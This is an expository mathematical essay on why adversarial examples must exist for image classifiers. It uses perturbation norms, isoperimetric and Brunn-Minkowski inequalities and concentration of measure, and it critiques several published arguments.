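# When adversarial examples must exist: geometry, bounded pixel values and quantisation

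## Images as points in a bounded space

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier (a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list) gives it a different label. A person may see no difference between the original image and the changed one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and argued that neural networks are vulnerable to them because the networks behave too much like linear functions.

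Other researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the space that contains the images. Every pixel value has a lower and an upper limit, and a digital file stores it as one of finitely many levels. These researchers use geometry or counting to derive from these two facts that small label-changing perturbations must exist for any classifier. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) applies its argument to human vision too, because a person who labels images on a screen also divides the possible images into classes. How much these arguments prove depends on the meanings of "small", "label-changing" and "must exist", each of which the literature uses in several senses.

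### From a picture to a point

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, consists of 784 numbers. In a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in 784-dimensional space. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 32 by 32 colour image, the format of CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, has 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 150,528. The number of values is the input dimension, n.

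Ordinary 8-bit files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 brings every value into the range from 0 to 1. The points whose n coordinates all lie in that range form the unit cube, which is a square for n = 2 and an ordinary cube for n = 3. Its sides have length 1 for every n, but its longest diagonal, from the all-black image to the all-white one, has length √n, which is 28 for the MNIST format and about 388 for the 224 by 224 colour format.

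Only some points of the cube correspond to a digital file. Dai and Gifford define these as the images whose values are each one of 2^b equally spaced levels from 0 to 1 inclusive, where b is the bit depth. These points form the pixel grid. Neighbouring levels are 1/(2^b − 1) apart. At 8 bits, this gap is one grey level, which is 1/255 or about 0.0039. An image of four pixels at one bit each has 16 possible versions, which are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. At 8 bits, the number of possible 28 by 28 grey images has 1,889 digits, and the number of possible 224 by 224 colour images has 362,508 digits (arithmetic).

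A classifier assigns a label to every point, which divides the cube or the grid into non-overlapping decision regions, one for each label. The regions may have any shape and any number of pieces. A program that can also answer "don't know" has one more region. The classifier must label meaningless inputs as well as photographs, and the meaningless inputs far outnumber the photographs. An image with random values in every pixel looks like static on an untuned television.

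### How large is a perturbation?

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, and δ for the list of n differences between them. Five measures of size are in common use:

- L0 size: the number of values that change.
- L1 size: the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 size: the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L-infinity size: the largest single change.
- Mean squared error (MSE): the squared L2 size divided by n.

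Suppose that all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change by one grey level. The changes sum to 150,528/255 = 590.3. The Euclidean length is √150,528/255 = 1.52, the largest change is 1/255, and the MSE is (1/255)², or about 0.000015. The other rows show the same change in smaller formats (all figures are calculated).

| Image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
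| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 3.07 | 0.110 | 0.0039 | 0.0000154 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 12.05 | 0.217 | 0.0039 | 0.0000154 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 590.3 | 1.52 | 0.0039 | 0.0000154 |

For the same change to each value, the L2 size is larger in larger formats. An L2 size of 1.52 corresponds to one grey level per value in the largest format but nearly 14 grey levels per value in a 28 by 28 digit (arithmetic), so a bound on L2 size means little without knowing n.

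The measures can also rank two perturbations in opposite orders. In the large colour image, changing just two values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 size of 1.41, a little less than that of the one-level change everywhere. The L0 and L1 sizes fall to 2, but the L-infinity size rises from 0.0039 to 1. Attacks that aim for a low L0 size can change very few values. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) gives as the extreme case an experiment by Su and colleagues, who report fooling three networks on 70.97% of the tested images by altering one pixel in each. Altering one colour pixel changes up to three values, so its L0 size as counted here is at most 3.

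Because pixel values have limits, no single change can exceed 1. The square of each change is therefore no larger than the change, so the squared L2 size is at most the L1 size, which is at most the L0 size (the number of changed values). Dai and Gifford use this to turn a theorem about L0 size into theorems about the other measures. The conversion would fail without limits on pixel values, because changing a single value could then move the image any distance.

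### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 size that produced that label while keeping all values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to approximate it. This succeeded on every sample they tried, for networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs and frames from YouTube videos. For 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.006508. If the paper calculated this as it did in its digit experiments, using the square root of the mean squared error, it equals about 1.7 grey levels per value (0.006508 × 255).

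Experiments on digit images show that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 made one small network misclassify its entire training set, while larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused it no errors.

In the same year, another group, working in computer security, reached similar results. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published at a conference in 2013) altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7. They too kept the pixel values between 0 and 1, and they allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, or an L1 size of 19.6. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files, and adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade its linear version. Evasion attacks are older than both papers. *Wild Patterns*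 (2017), a history of the field, traces the first systematic ones to work on linear spam filters.

### Three definitions of success

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, and c(x) for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature, which differ in what they compare with the new prediction f(x′):

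- Prediction change: f(x′) differs from f(x), the classifier's earlier answer.
- Error region: f(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the altered image. The altered image then lies in the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original.

If the classifier labels the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label and the definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, expect this to hold nearly always for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

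It fails for borderline images, such as a handwritten 4 whose upper strokes almost touch. Darkening a few pixels closes the gap and changes the true label from 4 to 9. Four classifiers could respond as follows.

| Label for the original (truly 4) | Label for the altered image (truly 9) | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 4 | no | yes | no |
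| 9 | 9 | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 4 | yes | yes | no |

The classifier in the top row makes no mistakes, but it still has an adversarial example under two of the definitions. A perfect classifier can't have one under the error-region definition, because it has no error region. Theorems that use this definition must therefore assume that the classifier makes some errors, whereas theorems about prediction change also apply to perfect classifiers.

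Diochnos and colleagues also studied a case in which the definitions give very different distances. The inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and the true label is "yes" when all the bits on a certain list equal 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits, and the classifier has learned a list with those 5 plus 95 unnecessary ones. A random string has about 50 zeros among the 100 listed bits, so under the definition that requires changing the classifier's output, the distance is about 50 flips. Under the definition that requires an error, it is only 2 or 3, because setting the 5 true bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no".

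### What "must exist" can mean

The weakest existence claim is that some input has a close neighbour with a different label. On the pixel grid, this is easy to prove for any classifier that uses at least two labels. If the classifier gives two images different labels, we can change one image into the other by moving one value by one grey level at a time. The label must switch at some step, and the images just before and after that step differ by one grey level in one value. Dai and Gifford also observe, in passing, that any class that doesn't cover the whole space contains some non-robust images. This argument doesn't establish whether anyone would ever encounter such images.

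A stronger claim concerns most inputs drawn uniformly from the space, meaning that each value is chosen independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The probability of landing in a region then equals the region's share of the cube's volume, or of the grid's images, so a proof can work by measuring or counting. Dai and Gifford prove their result for most images in all but one class, but the excluded class may be the largest, so the result may not cover most images overall. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, likewise require the class in question to fill no more than half of the cube, though they allow its images to follow a non-uniform distribution if it is not too concentrated anywhere.

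The uniform claim does not imply that most natural images have adversarial examples, which is what matters to users of image classifiers. Suppose the world held 10^30 different photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The number of points in the grid has 362,508 digits, so the photographs would be such a small share of it that a theorem could hold for 99.9999% of the grid and fail for every photograph. Diochnos and colleagues accept that their bounds do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Shafahi and colleagues go further and call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and the measure of size, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

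Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every natural image they tried, but they tested only a handful of networks, so their experiments leave open whether another classifier would have resisted.

### Expansion, with two pixels

The arguments about volume all rely on expanding a set. The expansion of a set by a distance ε is the set together with every point within ε of it. Let E be everything outside a given decision region. A perturbation of size ε or less can move an image from the region into E exactly when the image lies in the expansion of E, so the robust images, which no such perturbation can move into E, are those outside the expansion. If E must grow by a lot when it expands, few robust images can remain. An isoperimetric inequality guarantees a minimum amount of growth for a set of given volume, whatever its shape.

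A two-pixel image illustrates this. It is a point in a square of side 1, with the first value measured across and the second upwards. Consider how short a border a region of area 0.1 can have with the rest of the square. A disc in the middle has a border of length 1.12, a half-disc against one side 0.79, and a quarter-disc in a corner only 0.56 (arithmetic), because the parts of the outline along the square's edge don't count as border. Brezis and Bruckstein (2021), in *A sharp relative isoperimetric inequality for the square*, computed the least possible border for every area. The two shapes that matter are a quarter-disc of area A, whose border has length √(πA), and a straight cut across the square, which has length 1. Both also appear in *The relative isoperimetric profile of a unit square with a central square* (Byassee, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which extends the problem to a square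 with a hole. The straight cut is shorter once the area passes 1/π, or about 0.32 (arithmetic).

Moving a region's border outwards by a small distance ε adds an area of roughly the border's length times ε, so a region with a short border grows slowly. If we cut the square in half parallel to one side and expand one half by 0.1, its area grows from 0.5 to 0.6, and 80% of the points in the other half stay out of reach. No other region with half the area grows less, because the advancing border always has length at least 1 (arithmetic). So most two-pixel images are safe from a perturbation of 0.1 with this cut. With very many pixels, almost all of the volume lies close to any set that holds at least half of it, which is called concentration of measure.

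The shape that grows least when expanded by ε is also harder to find in the cube. Even in the square, it changes from a quarter-disc to a straight cut as the area increases. Shafahi and colleagues note that in the n-dimensional cube it depends on ε as well as on the volume, so they use inequalities that bound the growth without identifying the shape.

On the pixel grid, we can measure an expansion by counting the images in it. Dai and Gifford connect two images with a line whenever they differ in exactly one value, so the number of lines on the shortest path between any two images is their L0 distance. For example, there are 512 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. Changing up to three pixels in any one of them gives an expansion of 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 images, about a quarter of the space.

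## Compactness and the distance from a typical point to a class boundary

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing. We can use its theorems to prove that a classifier has a boundary between two labels, or that two classes of images don't touch. We can't use them alone to determine how far a typical image lies from the boundary, because stretching changes distances. Estimating that distance also requires information about volume.

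### Why every classifier has a boundary

The unit cube is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two non-empty closed sets with no point in common. Suppose a classifier labels image x "cat" and image y "dog". Any weighted average of their pixel values also lies between 0 and 1, so the straight line from x to y stays inside the cube. At some point on this line, the "cat" label stops. Images labelled "cat" and images with another label both lie arbitrarily close to that point, so it is a boundary point. The proof assumes only that the classifier uses two labels.

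A halving search finds two such images quickly. It labels the blend halfway along the line, keeps a half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. The original images differ by at most 1 in each value, so after 8 halvings the remaining two differ by at most 1/256, less than one grey level (1/255), at any resolution. On the pixel grid, the same search works along the path of one-level steps described earlier. The shortest such path between two 224 by 224 colour images has at most 255 × 150,528 = 38,384,640 steps. Labelling 26 images on the path is enough to find two neighbours with different labels, because 2^26 exceeds the number of steps.

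A class boundary may be far from almost every image. For example, a classifier that labels the all-black image "black" and every other image "other" has its only boundary point at one corner of the cube. For 28 by 28 images, the L2 distance from a random image to that corner is typically about √(784/3), or 16.2 (arithmetic). Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that even a perfectly trained network has borderline images whose label changes after a slight alteration, and tries to prove that almost every image is this vulnerable.

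### The gap between closed classes

If two closed classes of images, A and B, have no image in common, compactness guarantees that the smallest distance between them is greater than zero. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and a set of images is compact if it is both closed and bounded. Pixel values are limited, so every set of images is bounded, and A and B are therefore compact. There is a sequence of pairs, each with one image from A and one from B, whose distances approach the smallest possible value. Because A and B are compact, a subsequence of these pairs converges to a pair with one image in A and the other in B. No other pair is closer, and the two images are different because the classes have none in common, so the distance between them is greater than zero.

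The proof needs both conditions. In an unbounded plane, the curve y = 1/x and the horizontal axis are closed and never meet, but they come arbitrarily close. In the cube, the images whose first value is below 1/2 and those whose first value is 1/2 or more form two sets that share no image, but the distance between them is zero. This is possible because the first set isn't closed.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if the gap between classes A and B is 2r, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. Their classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image in A is at least 2r from B, so after a perturbation smaller than r it is still less than r from A and more than r from B, and its label stays the same.

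This is consistent with the connectedness argument, because two disjoint, non-empty closed sets can't cover the whole cube. Some images must therefore belong to neither class, and the boundary runs through them.

Dube's compactness argument works only if we leave ambiguous images out of both classes. Dube reasons that if a sequence of images in a class converges, its limit should belong to the class too, which makes the class compact. A handwritten 4 can gradually become a 9 as its upper strokes close. If every image in that continuous series counts as either a 4 or a 9, some image is a limit of 4s and also a limit of 9s. Because both classes are closed, that image belongs to both, so the classes are no longer disjoint.

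Compactness also sets no minimum size for the gap. On the pixel grid, two classes may be a single grey level apart. Then r is half a level, and robustness to smaller changes has no practical value because no digital file can store them.

Yang and colleagues therefore measured the gap on four datasets. They found the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, half that distance in grey levels, and the perturbation size that researchers typically allow in experiments (the conversions to grey levels are arithmetic). SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

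| Dataset | Smallest gap (L-infinity) | Half the gap, in grey levels | Typical attack, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 94 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27 | 8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 23 | 1.3 |

The last two rows exclude a few images. SVHN's exclusions are one picture that appears twice with different labels, which makes the gap zero, and one very noisy example. Restricted ImageNet's are three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were larger in all four datasets, and the smallest was 0.110, for SVHN.

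These gaps are between finite samples, so adding images can only shrink them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness over the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turned up in the test sets. Their classifier also requires the distance to each complete class, which nobody can calculate from a sample. Labelling an image by its nearest training example is a different rule, and it can mislabel a new photograph of a dog that lies nearer to a training photograph of a cat than to any training photograph of a dog. For these datasets, the measurements do rule out the explanation that trained networks fail because the sampled classes lie too close together.

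### An argument from the dimension of the output

Another topological argument concerns the networks themselves. A classifier takes n pixel values and returns m scores, usually one per label, where m is normally much smaller than n. In *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, Badger (2023) claims that trained classifiers are "approximately bijective". A bijective function pairs each input with exactly one output and each output with one input. No continuous function can do this between spaces of different dimension. Badger concludes that classifiers must be approximately discontinuous, and that adversarial examples occur where the output almost jumps.

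The theorem about continuous functions is correct, but Badger overstates it by claiming that no bijection from the plane to the line is continuous anywhere. One counterexample uses rings around the origin, with radii from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. It pairs the points of each ring, in any order, with the numbers whose absolute values lie in the same range, which is possible because the two sets have equally many points. It pairs the points beyond the outermost ring with the remaining numbers, and the origin with 0. Inputs near the origin have outputs near 0, so this bijection is continuous at the origin.

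The more serious problem is applying the theorem to classifiers. As evidence that classifiers are nearly bijective, Badger calculated the smallest L1 distance between the outputs for any two images in a dataset. It was 0.92 for MNIST, 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) with duplicates removed, so no two images had the same output.

Functions that change very gradually also pass this test. One example is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with random weights whose squares add up to 1. It almost certainly gives every image in a finite dataset a different output, even though it reduces n dimensions to one. A perturbation changes the sum by at most its L2 norm, so nothing like a jump occurs. Badger concedes that classifiers are continuous and that, over all possible inputs, different images can usually share an output. He treats approximate bijectivity as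 a matter of degree, but he doesn't prove a theorem linking the degree to a steep change in the output or derive a bound on the size of a perturbation.

His experiments compare changing the input by the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues with changing it by random noise. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The "expansion ratio" is the output change per unit of input change under this method, divided by the same quantity under random noise. As the steps became smaller, the ratio grew in classifiers but hardly at all in an autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input) with no layer narrower than the input. In autoencoders with a narrow middle layer, the growth fell in between, and the ratio grew more when the layer was narrower.

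A high ratio alone doesn't indicate a near-jump. For a plain sum of 784 values, the ratio of the average changes is √784 = 28 at every step size, because the sign method makes all the changes add up while random changes mostly cancel. A ratio that grows as the steps shrink is better evidence of steepness, but one of Badger's results suggests that a change of dimension isn't enough to cause this growth. He tested a generator, a network that turns 100 numbers into an image and is trained against a second network. The ratio grew strongly in the trained generator but very little in the generator before training, although the input and output dimensions were the same. Badger attributes the difference to the training method.

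### Most of a ball lies near its surface

Dube estimates the typical distance to a boundary from volume, starting with a decision region in the shape of an n-ball. This is the set of all points within a distance R of a centre, so it is a disc for n = 2. Pick a point uniformly from the ball. The points more than aR from the surface, where a lies between 0 and 1, form a smaller ball of radius (1 − a)R. Shrinking a shape by a factor of 1 − a in every direction multiplies its volume by (1 − a)^n, so

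P(distance to the surface ≤ aR) = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

When a = 0.01, the outer shell is 1% of the radius thick. It contains 2% of a disc and 3% of a three-dimensional ball, but 63% of a ball in 100 dimensions and 99.96% in 784 (arithmetic).

The same formula gives a mean distance of R/(n + 1). The mean of any quantity that is never negative equals the area under the graph of its probability of exceeding t, plotted against t. Here that probability is (1 − t/R)^n, and the area under it from 0 to R is R/(n + 1). Half of the points lie closer than the mean, within about 0.69R/n of the surface (arithmetic).

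The result depends on the limits on pixel values, because the mean distance would not shrink if R grew in proportion to n. No two images in the unit cube are more than √n apart. Dube defines the radius R of a region as half the largest distance between two of its points, so R is at most √n/2. Dividing by n + 1 gives a mean distance that falls in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling both sides of an image quadruples n and halves the distance.

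Dube finds that R grows in the same way for natural images whose pixel values have no fixed limits. Each doubling of the resolution adds finer detail, and the power of this detail decreases geometrically from one doubling to the next. The total power per pixel therefore stays bounded, and the length of the image, treated as a vector of n numbers, grows in proportion to √n.

Volume gives a tighter limit on the mean distance to the boundary. A decision region in the cube has a volume of at most 1, and a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about √n/√(2πe), or 0.242√n. The table compares the mean distance to the boundary in this ball with the limit for a radius of √n/2. All figures are calculated.

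| Image | R of a ball of volume 1 | Mean distance to its surface | The same, in grey levels | Limit from R = √n/2, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 6.81 | 0.0087 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 13.4 | 0.0044 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 93.9 | 0.00062 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

These are L2 distances, so the 2.2 grey levels in the top row correspond to changing one pixel value by 2.2 levels, or all 784 values by 0.08 levels each. The smallest change a digital image allows is one grey level in one pixel value, which has an L2 size of 1/255. The mean distance in the ball of volume 1 is smaller than this when n is above about 3,800, roughly a 62 by 62 grey image, so the formula can't hold literally on the pixel grid.

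The region's volume must shrink exponentially with the dimension n before the radius of a ball of equal volume changes much. In 784 dimensions, dividing the volume by 1,000 reduces the radius by only 0.9% (1000^(−1/784) ≈ 0.991).

### From balls to other shapes

The balls in the table serve only as a comparison for other regions of the same volume. Decision regions of real networks aren't balls, and the balls in the table don't fit inside the cube, where the largest possible radius is 1/2. Dube's general theorem is that in a region of any shape, the typical distance to the surface becomes negligible relative to the region's radius as n grows. His proof uses the isoperimetric inequality, by which the ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. He infers that the points of any other shape are, on average, closer to its surface.

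The conclusion is right, but surface area alone doesn't prove it. In a plane, a disc with thousands of fine hairs can have a longer outline than a narrow strip of the same area, even though most points of the disc are much farther from the edge than points of the strip are. Surface area determines the volume of a shell only when the shell is very thin, and Dube needs the volume of shells of every thickness.

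The Brunn-Minkowski inequality supplies the missing step. For two sets A and B in n dimensions, let A + B be the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. Then

vol(A + B)^(1/n) ≥ vol(A)^(1/n) + vol(B)^(1/n).

If B is a ball of radius t around the origin, A + B is the expansion of A by t, so the inequality gives the minimum growth of a set. Gardner (2002) notes in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality*, a survey of its uses, that it can be proved in a page. Leinster (2017), in an introduction with the same title, explains that the sets needn't be convex, and that letting the radius of B shrink to zero gives the inequality for surface area. Dube's argument thus relies on the surface-area inequality, which is a limiting case of the result it needs.

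The proof of an isoperimetric lemma in *Minimizers for nonlocal perimeters of Minkowski type* (2017) applies the inequality to the inside of a shape. Take a region M with the same volume as a ball of radius R. Let its core be the points more than t from the outside of M, and let ρ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the core.

1. Expanding the core by t never leaves M, because every point of the core is more than t from the outside.
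2. The volume of M is therefore at least that of the expanded core.
3. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality turns this into R ≥ ρ + t, so ρ is at most R − t.
4. The core's share of M is (ρ/R)^n, which is at most (1 − t/R)^n.

So the probability that a uniform point of M lies deeper than t is at most the probability for the ball of equal volume. As before, the mean distance to the surface is the area under the curve of this probability against t, so it is at most R/(n + 1) for any shape. By direct calculation, the points of a square of area 1 lie on average 0.167 from its edge, compared with 0.188 for a disc of the same area.

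Dube also assumes that R, the radius of the ball with the same volume as the region M, is at most half of M's greatest width, D. The same inequality proves this. Adding M to its mirror image through the origin gives the set of all differences between points of M. This set fits in a ball of radius D, and by the inequality its volume is at least that of a ball of radius 2R, so R is at most D/2. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, D is at most √n, so the mean distance is at most √n/(2(n + 1)). This gives Dube's theorem for bounded pixels, in which the bound on the expected perturbation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

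### The walls of the cube

So far, "surface" has meant the whole outside of a region, including any part against a wall of the cube. No images lie beyond a wall, so being close to one doesn't help an attacker.

A program that labels every image "cat" has no adversarial examples, yet a random image lies very close to the surface of its decision region, which is the entire cube. The distance to the nearest wall of the cube exceeds t only if all n pixel values lie between t and 1 − t, which has probability (1 − 2t)^n. Integrating this probability from t = 0 to 1/2 gives a mean distance of 1/(2(n + 1)). For a 28 by 28 image this is 0.16 grey levels, because at least one of 784 random values is almost certain to be very near 0 or 1.

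A classifier with two labels can use the walls in the same way. Suppose its label depends only on the first pixel value, and is "dark" if that value is below 1/2 and "light" otherwise. The shortest way to change the label is to move that one value across 1/2. For a random "dark" image, the distance to the "light" region is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, so its mean is 1/4 for every n. The next table gives the calculated mean distances in grey levels.

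| Image | Ball of volume 1, to its surface | Cube, to the nearest wall | "Dark" region, to the "light" region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 2.2 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 1.1 | 0.041 | 64 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 0.16 | 0.00085 | 64 |

This classifier cuts the cube in half, as the straight cut did with two pixels. At any resolution, 80% of the images in either half are again too far from the other half for a perturbation of L2 size 0.1 to reach it. Only 0.8% of "dark" images are within one grey level of the "light" region (arithmetic).

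The one-pixel classifier refutes Dube's absolute result for the cube, but not his relative one. Each label's region has a radius of about √n/2, so the typical distance of 1/4 to the class boundary becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. That distance is also small compared with the typical distance between two random images, which is √(n/6), or about 158 in the largest format (arithmetic). The "cat" program refutes both results in the cube, because no perturbation changes its output.

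If the images filled a ball of fixed radius instead of a cube, then in many dimensions two sets of images could stay a given distance apart only if at least one had a very small volume. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024), an economics paper, shows this using the Brunn-Minkowski inequality. For a ball of radius 1 and a gap of 0.1, the smaller set can hold at most 38% of the volume in 784 dimensions and 2% in 3,072 (arithmetic). In the cube, the images with a first value below 0.45 and those with a first value above 0.55 are also 0.1 apart, but each set holds 45% of the volume in any dimension.

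Dube's condition for avoiding this problem is that each positive class, meaning one the network was trained to recognise, must be surrounded by its complement. He observes that this holds automatically for a compact region in unbounded space. For 8-bit images, he requires that it must be possible to leave the region through its surface and reach images with another label.

That excludes realistic cases too. Any region that contains an image with a completely black or white pixel reaches a wall. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so a region that contains even one of them fails the condition. The decision regions also fill the whole cube, including its walls, so they can't all satisfy the condition. Dube's setting has a negative class for everything outside the positive classes, and this class can occupy the walls, but a digit classifier with ten labels and no "none of these" option has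 no such class.

On the pixel grid, a surrounded region that stays off the walls contains no image with a value of 0 or 255, so it can hold at most a fraction (254/256)^n of all 8-bit images with n values. This works out to 0.2% for 28 by 28 grey images and about 3 in 100 billion for 32 by 32 colour images.

A bound for the cube must therefore include only the part of a class's surface that borders another class, as the border lengths in the two-pixel square did.

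### Uniform points and natural images

Where the condition holds, the theorem describes a point chosen uniformly from a decision region. Dube justifies the uniform choice by assuming a very accurate network, one whose positive labels are very likely to be correct. But people measure accuracy on photographs or handwritten digits, and high accuracy on those is weak evidence of how the network labels uniformly chosen points, nearly all of which look like static.

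Real images could all lie in the part of the region that the theorem doesn't cover. If the region is a ball of volume 1 in 784 dimensions, the points within half its radius of the centre make up 2^−784 of the volume, about 1 part in 10^236. Each of them is at least 3.4 from the surface, which is the length of a change of 31 grey levels in every pixel. If every natural image with this label were in that inner ball, the classifier would be very robust on all of them. A point chosen uniformly from the whole ball would still be, on average, as close to the surface as a change of 2.2 grey levels in a single pixel.

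A robust classifier for separated classes can coexist with Dube's theorem because a class can fill a tiny share of the cube and still contain a vast number of images. Suppose that a class of 28 by 28 images sits inside a surrounded decision region, and that every image in the class can withstand any perturbation of L2 size 1, equivalent to changing every value by about 9 grey levels. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, the class then fills at most about 1 part in 10^54 of the cube. The same share of the pixel grid would still contain at least 10^1,800 images (arithmetic), more than enough for every digit that anyone will ever write. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find that real image classes are strongly localised, and increasingly so at higher resolutions.

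Dube considers a related remedy, in which the classifier also assigns the class label to a "halo" of images around the class. For a ball-shaped class, a halo whose thickness is 1% of the radius multiplies the labelled volume by 1.01^n. This works out to a factor of about 2,400 for 28 by 28 grey images and 2 × 10^13 for 32 by 32 colour images. He concludes that filling the halo with training examples may be infeasible. Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule covers the whole halo without any examples from it, but it requires a way to measure the distance to the class.

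## Volume bounds for continuous pixel values

The one-pixel classifier shows that the typical L2 distance to a class boundary need not shrink as images get larger. Shafahi and colleagues proved that this distance also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on n. If a decision region fills at most half of the cube, nearly all of it lies within a fixed L2 distance of the other regions, whatever its shape. They extended this result from random points to classes of images, provided that no class is too concentrated in any part of the cube.

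### The concentration function

The concentration function, α(ε), is defined for any space that has a distance and a probability for each region, such as the cube with L2 distance and volume. It is the largest possible probability of the points more than ε away from a set A, where A can be any set with a probability of at least 1/2.

With a single pixel value, the cube is the segment from 0 to 1. The set that leaves the most points out of reach is one half of the segment, so α(ε) = 1/2 − ε. Adding pixels can't make α(ε) smaller than this, because a classifier may ignore all values but one. The exact form of α(ε) is known only for a few spaces. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2024) gives the sphere and the Gaussian distribution as examples, and Shafahi and colleagues use both.

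### The sphere

A hemisphere grows least of all sets that cover half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, when each is expanded by the same distance along the surface. If a class is spread evenly over a decision region that covers at most half of the sphere, its safe images therefore occupy no more area than the points farther than ε from a hemisphere. Shafahi and colleagues, citing a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, state that this area is at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere's total area.

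*Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024) quotes the book's bound with n − 2 in the exponent instead of n − 1. The theorem still holds, because the paper proves a stronger bound, ½ exp(−nε²/2), for every n above 2. Substituting a distance of ε = 0.1 into this bound shows that at most 1% of the sphere is out of reach in 784 dimensions, and at most about 1 part in 10 million in 3,072 dimensions.

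The limit falls as n increases because the sphere's diameter stays at 2 while the cube's diagonal grows. Giving the sphere a radius of √(n/12), the typical distance of a random image from the centre of the cube, makes the two comparable. The limit then works out to ½ exp(−6ε²), which does not depend on n.

### From Gaussian noise to the cube

Nobody knows which shapes in the cube gain the least volume when expanded, so Shafahi and colleagues derive a bound from the known answer for the Gaussian distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

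1. Draw n independent standard normal numbers and apply Φ to each. The results are uniform between 0 and 1, so this map turns Gaussian noise into random points of the cube.
2. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Two noise vectors at L2 distance r therefore become two images at most r/√(2π) apart.
3. For Gaussian noise, the set of given probability that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. A set with probability 1/2 or more therefore has a probability of at least Φ(r) after expansion by r.
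4. Take a set A that fills at least half of the cube, and let B be the noise vectors that the map sends into A. Expand B by √(2π)ε. By step 2, the map sends every point of the expanded set to within ε of A.

The expansion of A by ε thus has a volume of at least Φ(√(2π)ε), and

α(ε) ≤ 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε).

If A has some other volume v, the same steps give at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π)ε).

A standard inequality simplifies the result. For positive x, 1 − Φ(x) is less than exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Putting x = √(2π)ε gives

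α(ε) < exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. The error is in the appendix, which states the tail inequality for the integral of exp(−t²), but the normal distribution requires exp(−t²/2). The paper's introduction uses π, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct the theorem in a footnote.

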